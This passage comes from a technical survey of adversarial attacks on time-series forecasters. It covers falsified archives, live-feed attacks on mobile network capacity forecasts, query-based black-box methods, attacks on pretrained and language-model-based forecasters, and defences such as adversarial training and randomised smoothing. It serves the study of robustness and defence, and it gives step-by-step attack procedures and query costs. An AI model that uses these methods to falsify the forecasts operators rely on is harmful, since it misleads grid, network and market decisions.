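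The comparison favours the unified attack because the other attacks produce up to 96 different values for the same reading, and the researchers picked one at random. Neighbouring readings then carry changes from unrelated windows, so the changes no longer work together.

Attacks are much weaker when each reading must have the same value in every window. On the traffic data with TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, the unified attack raised the error by 15.5 per cent. Seven gradient attacks that could give a reading different values in different windows raised it by 60 to 105 per cent. For FGSM, the increase fell from 85.9 per cent with separate values to 3.8 per cent with one randomly chosen value per reading. Results from attacks on separate windows can therefore greatly overstate what someone who falsifies stored data could achieve.

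Attacks that change the same hour differently in each request remain relevant where the attacker can alter requests on their way to the model, as in the man-in-the-middle attacks that Zhang and colleagues mention. If a company sends a full window to a forecasting service every hour, an attacker on the connection can change the value for hour 3 differently each time, and succeeds as long as the service does not compare successive requests.

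The unified attack can also only be used to rewrite an archive, not to falsify a live feed, because it needs data recorded after the reading it changes. To choose the change for one reading, it adds up gradients from windows that end up to 95 hours later, and it measures each window's error against the true values of the following 96 hours. The attacker therefore needs data from up to 191 hours, almost eight days, after the reading.

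### When the past is fixed and the future unknown

*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes attacking a model while its input is still arriving, using speech recognition as an example. The attacker can observe only past values and alter only later ones, so waiting reveals more of the series but leaves less of it to change.

An attacker can get around this problem by computing in advance a perturbation that works on almost any input. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) adds such a universal perturbation to a stream of market data and fools three trading algorithms on later data that the attacker had not seen. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) uses universal perturbations in targeted attacks, but the target is one of three classes (the price rises, falls or stays the same) rather than a curve. For a linear forecaster, a fixed δ shifts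 every forecast by the same Wδ, so the attacker can raise the forecast by a chosen amount without seeing the data. But to reach a chosen value, the attacker must also know what the model would have forecast.

*On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters* (Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil) instead lets the attacker react to the data as they arrive. Mobile operators use these forecasts to decide how much capacity to reserve for each cell of the network. Reserving too little breaks service agreements, while reserving too much wastes money. The models therefore train on a loss that penalizes shortfalls more than excess. With traffic scaled so that 1 is roughly its peak, a forecast 0.1 above demand has zero loss, and any further excess adds its own size to the loss. A forecast even slightly below demand has a loss of about 1.

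The attack is untargeted. In each time interval the attacker can add a fixed amount of traffic, ε, by switching on devices, or remove it by disconnecting devices that normally transmit. The attacker then

1. predicts the next traffic value with a separate model,
2. asks the operator's model, or a copy of it, for its forecast with the current reading unchanged, raised by ε and lowered by ε,
3. calculates the cost of each forecast, using the predicted traffic in place of the unknown true value,
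4. makes the change with the highest cost, or none if neither change raises it.

Miermont and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network for each cell to predict one step ahead from the last six readings. They simulated the attacker's own traffic model by adding noise to the true future values instead of building one. With ε at a tenth of peak traffic, the average cost for 25 cells in central Milan rose from 0.13 to 0.31 when the attacker predicted traffic well. It would have been about 0.40 with perfect knowledge of the next value. Less accurate predictions did less damage, but still more than changes in random directions.

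On a second dataset, from 30 base stations, the cost also started at 0.13 but rose only to 0.23. The attack changed the forecasts by a similar amount, about 21 per cent in Milan and 17 per cent in the second dataset. The cost rose more in Milan because many of the forecasts there included little spare capacity, so a small change pushed them below demand. The share of forecasts that fell short rose from 2.9 to 10.5 per cent in Milan, compared with 2.3 to 4.4 per cent in the second dataset.

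The effect fades when the attack stops. The first forecast is affected most, the second noticeably less, and after six forecasts the last altered reading has left the window. An attacker who wants lasting influence therefore has to keep altering new readings.

INTARG, an untargeted white-box attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, perturbs the input only when the model's prediction interval is unusually wide compared with a rolling record of recent widths. At an attack rate of 10 per cent, it attacks when the interval is in roughly the widest tenth. It computes the perturbation with FGSM or one of two iterated versions.

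The headline factor of 2.42 does not compare the error with and without an attack. It compares INTARG's error with that of a rival attack that ignores the intervals (0.241 against 0.100, on data from 25 houses in Texas). The results for a single household, using BIM, suggest that much of the difference comes from the choice of moments and not from the perturbation:

| Budget | Error under INTARG | Error under the rival attack |
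|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 |
| 0.10 | 0.289 | 0.203 |
| 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 |

Tripling the perturbation budget more than doubled the forecast error under the rival attack but raised it by only a tenth under INTARG. If INTARG's perturbations caused most of the error, the larger budget should have raised it more. More likely, INTARG picks moments, such as demand peaks, when the forecast is already poor. Settling this would require the error at those moments without an attack, which Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues do not report.

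### Holding a chosen curve

A targeted attacker faces a harder task than these untargeted attackers, because an operator sees a new forecast every hour and may distrust the forecasts if they keep changing. To be believable, a false peak at 6 p.m. has to appear in the forecasts made at noon, 1 p.m. and 2 p.m.

A targeted attacker can attack the next forecast without guessing the true future value, because the target takes its place. The attacker needs only the current window and the model's response to it. Miermont and colleagues' attacker, by contrast, has to guess the next traffic value to know which direction would make the forecast worse. Unknown future values become an obstacle for a targeted attacker when today's change must also work for later forecasts, whose inputs do not exist yet.

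Chen and Zhu treat this as a control problem. In their targeted attack, the attacker pushes the measured quantity itself, for instance a price, and each push carries over into later values. Write ŷ(t′|t) for the forecast made at time t about time t′, and u_t for the push at time t. The attacker minimises the expected value of

Σ β(t′|t) · (ŷ(t′|t) − y_adv(t′|t))² + λ · Σ u_t².

The weights β determine which forecasts matter. An attacker can set them to 1 for every forecast about one day, for every next-day forecast, or for all forecasts at all times. The second sum keeps the pushes small. If the system is linear, the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method, gives the best rule for choosing each push. Otherwise the attacker plans several steps ahead, makes only the first push, observes what happens and plans again. Replanning limits the effect of wrong guesses about the future.

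Chen and Zhu compare this with a greedy attacker, who considers only the immediate effect of each push. A small example with falsified readings shows why planning matters. Suppose the forecast is

0.4 · newest reading + 0.6 · previous reading,

and the attacker wants every forecast to be exactly 1 megawatt too high.

| Forecast | Greedy change to newest reading | Resulting shift | Planned change | Resulting shift |
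|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.38 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −4.06 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8.59 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The greedy attacker hits the target every time, but each change has to undo the effect of the one before, so the changes grow without limit. With a budget of 2 megawatts, the greedy attack would miss the target by half on every second forecast from the third onwards. The planner accepts one poor forecast at the start and then needs a constant change of only 1 megawatt. The trend-following forecaster is easier to keep on target because it gives the newest reading the largest weight. The greedy changes for the same target settle at 1 megawatt with this forecaster.

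A longer forecast horizon makes the task harder. If the model forecasts the next 24 hourly values, each update gives the attacker one new reading to alter and 24 forecast values to control. Earlier changes still affect the forecast, but the attacker can no longer adjust them. The targets the attacker can still achieve are mostly those that a steady or regularly repeating perturbation produces, such as a higher level or a larger daily swing. A higher level is the simplest, because in models that standardise each window internally, adding a constant to every reading shifts the forecast by the same amount. The change is conspicuous only at the start, while the window contains both altered and unaltered readings, and the attacker can make it less noticeable by raising the readings gradually.

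The budgets also tighten when the window moves:

- Altering the last quarter of every window, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, means altering every reading, since each one is at some point among the most recent. If an attacker may falsify only a quarter of all readings and cannot restore them, the altered ones end up spread across the window, where many have less influence.
- A budget scaled by the window's variance changes from hour to hour. A change that was within the limit during a volatile spell can exceed it once the window has become calm, so the attacker has to allow for the calmest window in which the reading will appear.
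- A frequency penalty on each window does not ensure that successive perturbations agree. A pattern that repeats every day avoids this conflict, because it contains nearly the same frequencies wherever the window starts.

These restrictions apply to recorded measurements. The German wind power model takes weather forecast maps as input, and the weather service replaces these with each new run. An attacker who controls that source can alter all the maps each time, so earlier changes do not limit the next attack. The new maps only need to be as close to the previous ones as successive forecasts normally are.

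## Attacks without the model's weights

Most of the attacks described so far compute gradients from the model's weights. An attacker who can only send inputs to a forecaster and read the forecasts that come back has two alternatives. One is to estimate the gradient from those forecasts. The other is to compute the perturbation on a substitute model, or surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the real one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, defines a transfer attack strictly: the attacker has the surrogate's weights and sends no queries to the target model while computing the perturbation. (A query is one input sent and one answer returned.)

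### What a gradient costs in queries

The simplest estimate changes one reading at a time. If g is the attacker's loss, μ a small number and uᵢ a change to reading i alone, then

gradient for reading i ≈ (g(x + μuᵢ) − g(x − μuᵢ)) / 2μ.

In the earlier example of a linear forecaster with three inputs, the attacker wants to raise both future steps by 0.3. Raising the third input by 0.01 lowers the loss from 0.0900 to 0.0870, and lowering that input by 0.01 raises the loss to 0.0930. The estimated gradient for that input is (0.0870 − 0.0930) / 0.02 = −0.30, the same value that backpropagation gives.

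Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), one of two black-box methods that Zhang and colleagues use, repeats this for every reading and then takes gradient steps as PGD does. For a window of 512 readings, each gradient takes 1,024 queries. Their PGD attack uses 300 steps, so running ZOO for the same number of steps would require 307,200 queries for a single forecast.

Their other method, the Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA), works without the gradient. It picks a direction at random from a fixed set and moves the input a small step that way. If the loss improves, it keeps the change. If not, it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it leaves the input unchanged. Each direction takes one or two queries, and measuring the starting loss takes one more.

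| Method | 128 readings | 512 readings |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO, one gradient | 256 | 1,024 |
| SimBA, one pass over single readings | 129–257 | 513–1,025 |
| SimBA, one pass over the slowest eighth of all waves | 17–33 | 65–129 |

SimBA saves few queries if it changes one reading at a time. It needs few queries if it searches over a small number of smooth waves instead, but the perturbation then can't contain fast changes.

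Both methods assume that the same input always produces the same forecast. Some models sample their forecasts at random, which can make the gradient estimate unreliable. If the loss in the example varied by 0.01 from one query to the next, the estimated gradient would have a typical error of 0.7, more than twice the gradient itself. The attacker would have to average over many queries or take larger steps.

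Natural evolution strategies estimate the gradient by shifting all the readings at once. The attacker tries several random directions and averages them, weighting each by how much it changed the loss. With ten directions in a space of 512 readings, the estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient (the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.14). If the attacker knew that the model reacts mainly to 32 frequencies and searched only among those, the cosine would be about 0.5.

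*TSFAdv*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, builds such knowledge into the estimate. It measures how sensitive forecasting models are to changes in the size and timing of each frequency, and uses the result to guide the search. With 200 queries allowed, the paper reports median improvements across seven model designs of 38.78 per cent in dynamic time warping, a distance between curves that allows for stretching in time, and 26.47 per cent in a measure of mismatched slopes. Both measure how badly the attack distorts the forecast rather than how close it comes to a chosen curve, so the results are for untargeted attacks.

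### Forecasters that need no training

A pretrained forecaster, such as Google's TimesFM, learns from a large collection of time series in many fields and then forecasts new ones without further training. According to *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), TimesFM learned from billions of real data points and needs no retraining for a new plant or sensor.

Everyone who runs a released model without modifying it uses the same weights. An attacker with a copy of TimesFM therefore has white-box access to every unmodified installation and needs no queries or surrogate model. Black-box attacks matter for models that run behind a paid service and for models that users have retrained privately.

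Zhang and colleagues attacked six pretrained forecasters on eight datasets: solar power, electricity use, transformer readings, Seattle road traffic, cloud computing, weather, births and sales. The models received 128 past readings and usually predicted the next 48. The attacker could alter between a quarter and all of the readings, with ε between 0.25 and 1. The table shows the relative error deviation (RED) for the untargeted attacks, averaged over all datasets. A RED of 1 means the error doubled.

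| Model | How it forecasts | Output | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | rollout | single values | 33.1 | 2.24 |
| TimeMoE | rollout | single values | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| UniTS | single pass | single values | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Moirai | single pass | distribution | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Chronos | rollout | distribution | – | 0.43 |
| TabPFN-TS | single pass | distribution | – | 1.35 |

Zhang and colleagues did not run PGD on Chronos or TabPFN-TS because, they say, these models sort values into bins. A tiny change usually leaves a value in the same bin, so there is no useful gradient. SimBA can still work if its steps are large enough to move a value into the next bin.

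TimesFM stands out because PGD multiplied its error on the electricity data by about 28, from 27 per cent of the average load to more than seven times the average load. The result shows that the model is unstable, but no operator would believe such a forecast, so an attacker who wants to mislead someone would need a much smaller effect. The low starting error does not explain the large relative increase, because UniTS started at 28 per cent on the same data and its error rose by less than a fifth.

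Zhang and colleagues also conclude that more accurate models are often more vulnerable, but their results support this only weakly. TabPFN-TS was the least accurate model on seven of the eight datasets and the second most vulnerable to SimBA, while UniTS was the least vulnerable and about as accurate as TimesFM.

SimBA generally did less damage than PGD, and ZOO did the least. However, ZOO had only 500 queries, too few to estimate two full gradients of a 128-step window when every reading can be changed, and it may have come last mainly because of this limit. SimBA worked best with wavelet directions, followed by single readings and then smooth cosine waves.

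### How far the forecasts followed a target

In the targeted attacks, the target was a transformed copy of the model's forecast. For these attacks, a RED of 1 means a perfect match with the target and 0 means no progress toward it. Each cell gives the RED for PGD, then for SimBA.

| Model | Flipped | Halved | Doubled | Upward drift | Last half shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.62 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.19 |
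| TimeMoE | 0.23 / 0.42 | −0.13 / 0.60 | −0.02 / 0.38 | 0.12 / 0.46 | −1.54 / −0.19 |
| UniTS | 0.45 / 0.14 | −0.76 / −0.40 | −0.01 / −0.40 | 0.09 / 0.04 | −2.61 / −2.26 |
| Moirai | 0.48 / 0.18 | 0.60 / 0.16 | 0.32 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.25 | 0.12 / −0.25 |
| Chronos | – / 0.06 | – / −0.14 | – / −0.16 | – / 0.06 | – / −0.49 |
| TabPFN-TS | – / 0.37 | – / 0.69 | – / 0.48 | – / 0.49 | – / −0.15 |

Using only queries, attackers moved the TimesFM, TimeMoE and TabPFN-TS forecasts roughly halfway to a target that changed the whole curve. An attacker trying to double the TimesFM forecast would have raised it to about one and a half times the original. The Chronos forecast hardly moved. These averages include large perturbation budgets, some of which let the attacker change every reading by a full unit of the window's variance, so they are evidence of influence over the forecast, not of precise control.

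When the target changed only the last quarter of the forecast, SimBA's score was negative for all six models. This is odd, because SimBA keeps a change only if it improves the loss. A search that lowers squared error can raise the absolute error used in the score, but only by a limited amount. If the target adds a constant c to a quarter of the steps, the forecast's mean absolute distance from the target starts at c/4 and its root mean squared distance at c/2. The mean absolute distance can never exceed the root mean squared distance, so a search that only lowers the root mean squared distance can at most double the mean absolute distance, for a score of −1. UniTS scored −5.07. If the shift was constant, the experiment must have departed from the printed rule, and the score is poor evidence that UniTS resists such attacks.

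### Budget, window length and model size

Unlike in targeted attacks, larger budgets kept increasing the damage in untargeted attacks, but the effect varied between datasets. Under SimBA, Moirai stayed stable on the births data at budgets that badly degraded its forecasts of the cloud computing data.

A longer window made forecasts more accurate when there was no attack, but also easier to disrupt with PGD. However, a black-box attacker needs four times as many queries to estimate a gradient for 512 steps as for 128.

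Larger versions of the same model were mostly more vulnerable to PGD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra capacity gives the attacker more directions to exploit. TimesFM was the exception. Its 200-million-parameter version was more vulnerable than its 500-million-parameter version, which they attribute to the larger version's poor accuracy before the attack. With SimBA, size had no consistent effect. If larger models have more weaknesses, a random search with few queries apparently does not find them.

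### Do sparsity and multi-task pretraining help?

Zhang and colleagues name two design features that may make a forecaster more robust. One is sparsity, as in TimeMoE, where a gate sends each input to a few of many small subnetworks. The other is pretraining on several tasks at once, as in UniTS.

SimBA raised TimeMoE's error more than PGD did on all eight datasets, and came closer to the target on every transformation of the whole curve. An attacker who has the weights can also run SimBA, so PGD's weak results on TimeMoE, which are the evidence that sparsity makes a model robust, don't measure its robustness. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gate disrupts the gradients PGD uses. Under SimBA, TimeMoE was more vulnerable than UniTS, Moirai and Chronos, none of which they describe as sparse.

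The evidence that UniTS is robust is stronger, since SimBA raised its error by only 7 per cent on average. But PGD raised it by 47 per cent, and on the sales data the error grew to about two and a half times its original size. UniTS also differs from the other models in architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot show that its extra pretraining tasks made it more robust. Pretraining the same network with and without those tasks would test this directly. Similarly, pretraining TimeMoE with and without its gate would test whether the gate improves robustness.

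Zhang and colleagues did not test Chronos 2 or Toto, which *TimeSAE* (2026), a paper on explaining forecasts, lists among the most recent pretrained forecasters.

### Forecasters built on language models

Some forecasting models are adapted from language models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked three systems in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*. LLMTime writes the series out as numbers and has a general language model continue the sequence. Time-LLM translates the series into representations that a language model can process, and learns that translation from a tenth of each dataset. TimeGPT was trained on time series from the start, so despite its name it is closer to TimesFM than to a language model.

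Their attack, directional gradient approximation (DGA), needs only two forecasts per attempt:

1. Request a forecast for the original input.
2. Add a small random signal θ to the input and request another.
3. Subtract the first forecast's distance to the target from the second's, and divide the result by θ at each reading. This is the estimated gradient.
4. Move every reading by the full budget, using only the sign of the estimate.

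The difference in step 3 is a single number, the same for every reading. The signs of the estimate are therefore either the signs of θ or their exact opposites. In effect the attack draws one random pattern of ups and downs and chooses between the pattern and its mirror image. In a linear model with 96 equally weighted inputs, such a pattern moves an output by about 8 per cent of the shift that the true gradient would achieve. (The printed formula also adds the step where it should subtract it, which would push the forecast away from the target.)

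Liu and colleagues allowed changes of 2 per cent of each dataset's mean. The models forecast 48 steps from 96 input steps. The table shows the percentage change in mean absolute error, first with random noise of the same intensity and then with DGA. The last two rows show ordinary forecasters trained on each dataset.

| Model | Transformer 1 | Transformer 2 | Traffic | Weather | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
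| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 5 / 15 | 13 / 22 | 11 / 56 | 6 / 27 | 20 / 31 |
| Time-LLM with GPT-2 | 14 / 23 | −2 / 22 | 21 / 31 | −3 / 53 | 3 / 36 |
| TimeGPT | 1 / 3 | 1 / 5 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 65 | 12 / 51 |
| iTransformer | −1 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 19 / 23 | 10 / 18 |
| TimesNet | 0 / 5 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 7 | 6 / 5 |

DGA usually worsened forecasts more than noise did, but noise raised the absolute error slightly more for Llama 2 on the second transformer dataset and for Mistral on the weather data. Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust than ordinary ones. The table supports this for GPT-4 and Time-LLM, but TimeGPT was about as robust as iTransformer on three of the five datasets. The language models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

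The paper calls the attack targeted, and formally it is, since it minimises the distance to a target sequence. But the target is white noise, a series of independent random values with the mean and standard deviation of the input. The attacker wants the forecast to lose its structure, and any random values will do. The experiment measures untargeted damage by this report's definitions, since the results table gives errors against the true future, not the distance to the target. Plots do show the forecasts' distribution moving towards a bell curve and the correlation between neighbouring values weakening, which fits that aim.

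White noise is also an awkward target when the attack minimizes squared error. If the noise has variance σ², its expected squared distance is σ² from a flat line at its mean and 2σ² from an independent sample of the same noise. An attacker who cannot reproduce the exact sequence therefore gets a lower expected error by flattening the forecast than by making it noisy.

### Training a network to imitate an attack

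An attacker who wants to alter many forecasts could run the queries once and reuse the results. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from nVITA, a black-box attack that changes only a few values in each window. nVITA keeps a population of candidate changes, each with a time, a variable and an amount. In every round it mutates and recombines the candidates and keeps the most effective ones. It has a targeted and an untargeted form.

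Xiao and colleagues ran nVITA with one altered value per window and collected 100 results. They then trained a small convolutional network to predict which value to alter and by how much. The trained network produces a new perturbation in under a second without querying the forecaster, whereas nVITA took 3.5 to 16 seconds on average on two of the datasets.

The saving comes only after many initial queries. With 15 candidates and 60 rounds, nVITA needs at least 900 queries per window, or about 90,000 for the 100 training examples.

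The evaluation measures loss of accuracy, so it is untargeted. The table shows results for electricity consumption in Germany, where the altered value could change by up to 20 per cent of the data's typical range. An error of 1 means the forecast is no better than always predicting the average.

| Forecaster | No attack | Imitation | nVITA | FGSM (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.917 | 1.298 |
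| GRU | 0.541 | 0.620 | 0.883 | 1.134 |
| LSTM | 0.557 | 0.659 | 0.790 | 0.986 |

Xiao and colleagues describe the imitation network's performance as comparable to nVITA's, but here it achieved only 23 to 44 per cent of nVITA's increase in error. The gap narrowed when they multiplied the network's perturbations by 1.75, and on the LSTM the network increased error more than nVITA did, but with larger changes to the data. Neither attack had much effect on oil price forecasts. For oil prices and exchange rates, the network chose the same value to alter as nVITA at most a fifth of the time. *GENADA* (2026) also uses a generative approach, but against time series classifiers.

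### Whether a targeted perturbation transfers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that untargeted perturbations transferred easily between large image classifiers, but targeted ones almost never produced the chosen label on a second model. Many more targeted perturbations succeeded when they were computed on several surrogate models at once.

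The best evidence on forecasting models concerns untargeted attacks. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* used each of four models in turn as the surrogate for attacking the other three. The table shows the average rise in squared error from the unified attack, which gives each reading the same perturbed value in every window that includes it.

| Data | With the model's own weights | Transferred |
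|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Electricity use | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Traffic | 9.5% | 2.1% |

The effect of a transferred attack depended on the surrogate. On the electricity data, perturbations computed on SegRNN, a recurrent network, raised the other models' errors by an average of 11.4 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for those computed on iTransformer. Yet an attack using iTransformer's own weights raised its error by 55.6 per cent, by far the most of the four models, so a model's vulnerability is evidently a poor guide to its value as a surrogate. On the traffic data, none of the eight rival attacks raised the error by more than 0.7 per cent after transfer, and two of them slightly lowered it on average.

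No published study appears to compare targeted and untargeted transfer between forecasters. The objective does suggest what to expect. Suppose the perturbation makes the surrogate's forecast match the target exactly. The real model then misses the target by

f(x + δ) − f_s(x + δ),

where f is the real model and f_s the surrogate. The attack transfers to the extent that the two models agree about the altered input. Unlike a classifier, a forecaster can also go part of the way.

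The linear example suggests that agreement depends on the target. The three-input forecaster can serve as the surrogate for a second forecaster whose weights are similar, (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) for the first future step and (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) for the second.

| Perturbation | Shift on surrogate | Shift on real model |
|---|---|---|
| Raise both steps by 0.3 | +0.30, +0.30 | +0.29, +0.28 |
| Raise the first, lower the second | +0.10, −0.05 | +0.10, +0.05 |

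The higher level transfers almost completely, but the change of slope does not, because it relies on small differences between the two rows of weights that vary from model to model. If neural forecasters behave similarly, an attacker without the weights could use a surrogate to raise or lower a forecast but would struggle to impose a particular shape. Measuring RED on a second model for each kind of target would settle this with little effort.

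### When the forecaster runs twice a day

A commercial forecasting service may answer 1,000 queries in minutes, but a weather centre produces a forecast only when new observations arrive. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 queries, a low number for a black-box attack, would take about 500 days with a model that runs every 12 hours. At that rate, *TSFAdv*'s 200 queries would take 100 days, and estimating one full gradient by finite differences, over more than five million grid values, would take over 13,000 years.

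Waiting between runs would not make finite differences work, because the method compares forecasts from nearly identical inputs and successive runs never start from the same state. Imgrund and colleagues therefore expect a black-box attacker to need a universal perturbation that works at many different times. The attacker could instead train a surrogate on the centre's published forecasts, but this would also be slow, since the surrogate could learn only from whatever weather occurs.

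Slow updates hinder an attacker less when there are few options to try. Miermont and colleagues' attack on mobile network forecasts can try every option with three queries per interval.

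## Defences and how far they hold

Keeping a model's weights secret slows attackers, but this does not help operators of models with public weights, such as TimesFM. Researchers have therefore tried to make forecasts less sensitive to altered inputs, and to detect or repair those inputs before the model uses them. A fair test of any such defence includes an attacker who knows about it and plans around it, but few published tests include one.

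### Training on attacked inputs

In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on inputs perturbed to be as damaging as possible. Heinrich and colleagues retrained both of their wind power models this way, by solving

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ in S ],

where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is an untargeted attack, which they approximated with PGD and recomputed against the current weights in every training iteration. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network saw only perturbed inputs. The true output y stays the same, so the network learns to forecast the right power from slightly false wind speeds.

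The table shows the results, with errors as percentages of installed capacity. A TARS of 1 means a fully robust model.

| | CNN, ordinary | CNN, adversarial | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error without attack | 5.24 | 6.22 | 12.90 | 13.24 |
| Error under untargeted attack | 46.18 | 7.77 | 15.30 | 14.99 |
| TARS, four targeted attacks | 0.00–0.01 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.90–0.93 |
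| TARS, four semi-targeted attacks | 0.01–0.10 | 0.46–0.67 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.82–0.88 |

The CNN became far more robust. Its DRS against the four target curves rose from at most 0.04 to between 0.85 and 0.90, meaning the attacks closed only about 10 to 14 per cent of the distance to their targets. Untargeted attacks now raise its error by 1.55 percentage points. A real change in wind of the permitted size could cause a rise that large, so the physical check that found a defect in the original network no longer finds one.

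Adversarial training raises the error by about a fifth when there is no attack, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. It lowers the CNN's average error if untargeted attacks hit more than about 2.5 per cent of forecasts. For the LSTM, attacks would have to hit more than half of all forecasts, because the training adds 0.34 points to the error without an attack and removes only 0.31 points under attack. An operator who fears a rare but very expensive false forecast might still use adversarial training for the CNN even if attacks are less frequent than 2.5 per cent.

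### Why untargeted training helps against targeted attacks

The CNN resists targeted attacks even though it was not trained on them, and the reason is the triangle inequality. If no perturbation within the budget can raise a forecast's error above E, and the attacker's target is a distance D from the truth, the attacked forecast must stay at least D − E from the target. When E is 7.77 points and D is 30 points, the attacker cannot bring the forecast closer than about 22 points to the target.

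The argument has two gaps. PGD finds a damaging perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so the true E may be larger than the measured error. Also, 7.77 is an average, so E will be much higher on some days.

Heinrich and colleagues report that targeted attacks still succeeded on individual forecasts, though three quarters of the forecasts had a TARS above 0.55 for every target. They do not describe what the failures have in common, but the inequality suggests that they may occur on days when the worst-case error is still large or when the target happens to be close to the truth. The semi-targeted results fit the second explanation. The attack was most successful when it aimed for 25 to 50 per cent of capacity, where the DRS was only 0.54, compared with 0.89 for 75 to 100 per cent. German wind output is often just below the 25 to 50 per cent range, so many forecasts needed only a small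 change to reach it.

Adversarial training is one of the few defences tested against an informed attacker, because PGD used the gradients of the retrained network. However, the test used the same budget, step size and number of steps as the training. Adversarial training can also produce gradients that mislead PGD without making the network robust, and a query-based attack would help to rule this out. On TimeMoE, one of the pretrained forecasters, the query-based attack SimBA did more damage than PGD.

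Heinrich and colleagues also suggest making national forecasts by running the robust LSTM for individual wind farms and scaling the results up to the region. Nobody has shown that this would be as accurate as a forecast from weather maps.

### When the training examples are made only once

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta, 2024) tested a simpler version of this defence against untargeted FGSM and BIM attacks. It added perturbed copies of the data to the training set of an LSTM that forecasts a household's daily power use. Without a defence, BIM raised the error from 0.076 to between 0.129 and 0.458, depending on the perturbation budget. With the perturbed copies in the training set, the error on perturbed data was 0.095, and the error on clean data rose from 0.076 to 0.080.

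The defence reportedly cut the error under attack by 94.81 per cent for a second LSTM, which predicts how many days a hard disk has left before it fails. But the error on clean data also fell, from 0.072 to 0.013. The original network was evidently far from its best, so the extra training probably accounts for some of the improvement.

Krishan and colleagues say they made the perturbed copies with the attacks they had run on the original network. If they also made the perturbed test data that way, the retrained network was never tested against an attack designed for its own weights, and the results are weak evidence of how well it would resist an informed attacker.

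Another defence perturbed the gradients inside the network during training instead of the data. On the hard disk data, both FGSM-based variants had higher errors against the smallest FGSM attack (0.142 and 0.146) than the model with no defence (0.124). The training perturbations were on average more than twice as large as those in that attack, so a defence tuned to one perturbation size can be harmful at another.

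### Averaging over noise

Adversarial training offers no guarantee. Randomised smoothing does. Instead of forecasting once from the input x, the operator adds random Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ to many copies of x and averages the forecasts:

g(x) = E[f(x + z)].

If every forecast lies between a and b, no perturbation can move this average by more than

(b − a) · ‖δ‖₂ / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4 · (b − a) · ‖δ‖₂ / σ.

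When the perturbation δ is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of x and of x + δ cover almost the same inputs, so the model's average forecasts over the two sets must be similar. The bound holds for every model and every attack, targeted or not, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

For the wind power LSTM, which takes eight wind speeds as input, an L∞ budget of 0.15 allows a perturbation with an L2 size of at most 0.15 · √8 ≈ 0.42. With σ = 1, such a guarantee would limit the change in a forecast to at most 17 per cent of capacity. But this would mean adding noise of roughly 3.3 metres per second to every wind speed, which would blur the forecast badly. Halving the noise doubles the bound to 34 per cent.

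For the CNN, the perturbation of the 42,500 map values behind each hourly forecast can have an L2 size of 31. With σ = 1, the formula gives a limit of more than 12 times capacity, which is too high to constrain the forecast. Lowering the limit to the LSTM's 17 per cent would take noise of 73 standard deviations. The guarantee is therefore useless for the model that needs it most, at least for perturbations spread over the whole map.

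Smoothing also takes computing time, because the operator has to run the model many times and average the forecasts. With 1,000 runs, the average can still have a standard error of up to 1.6 per cent of capacity.

Two papers from 2022 extend smoothing to models that forecast probabilities. The chance that an outcome falls below a given level lies between 0 and 1, so the bound applies to it directly. If ‖δ‖₂ is a tenth of σ, that chance can change by at most 4 percentage points. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* bounds the Wasserstein distance between the forecasts before and after the perturbation, so its guarantee covers changes to the spread as well as the mean.

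*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues) applies smoothing to models that forecast several related series together. The paper shows that these models need a defence because an attacker can harm the forecast for one series by altering past values of a few others, so an operator who inspects only the affected series finds nothing wrong. The paper also proposes a form of adversarial training in which the attack is learned alongside the forecaster.

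Certified defences are not much more advanced. Imgrund and colleagues note that no certifiably robust weather models exist yet. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that randomised smoothing's guarantees cover specific kinds of perturbation and may not fit attacks on energy data. For instance, an attacker can raise every reading by the same amount, producing a perturbation that has a large L2 norm but still looks natural.

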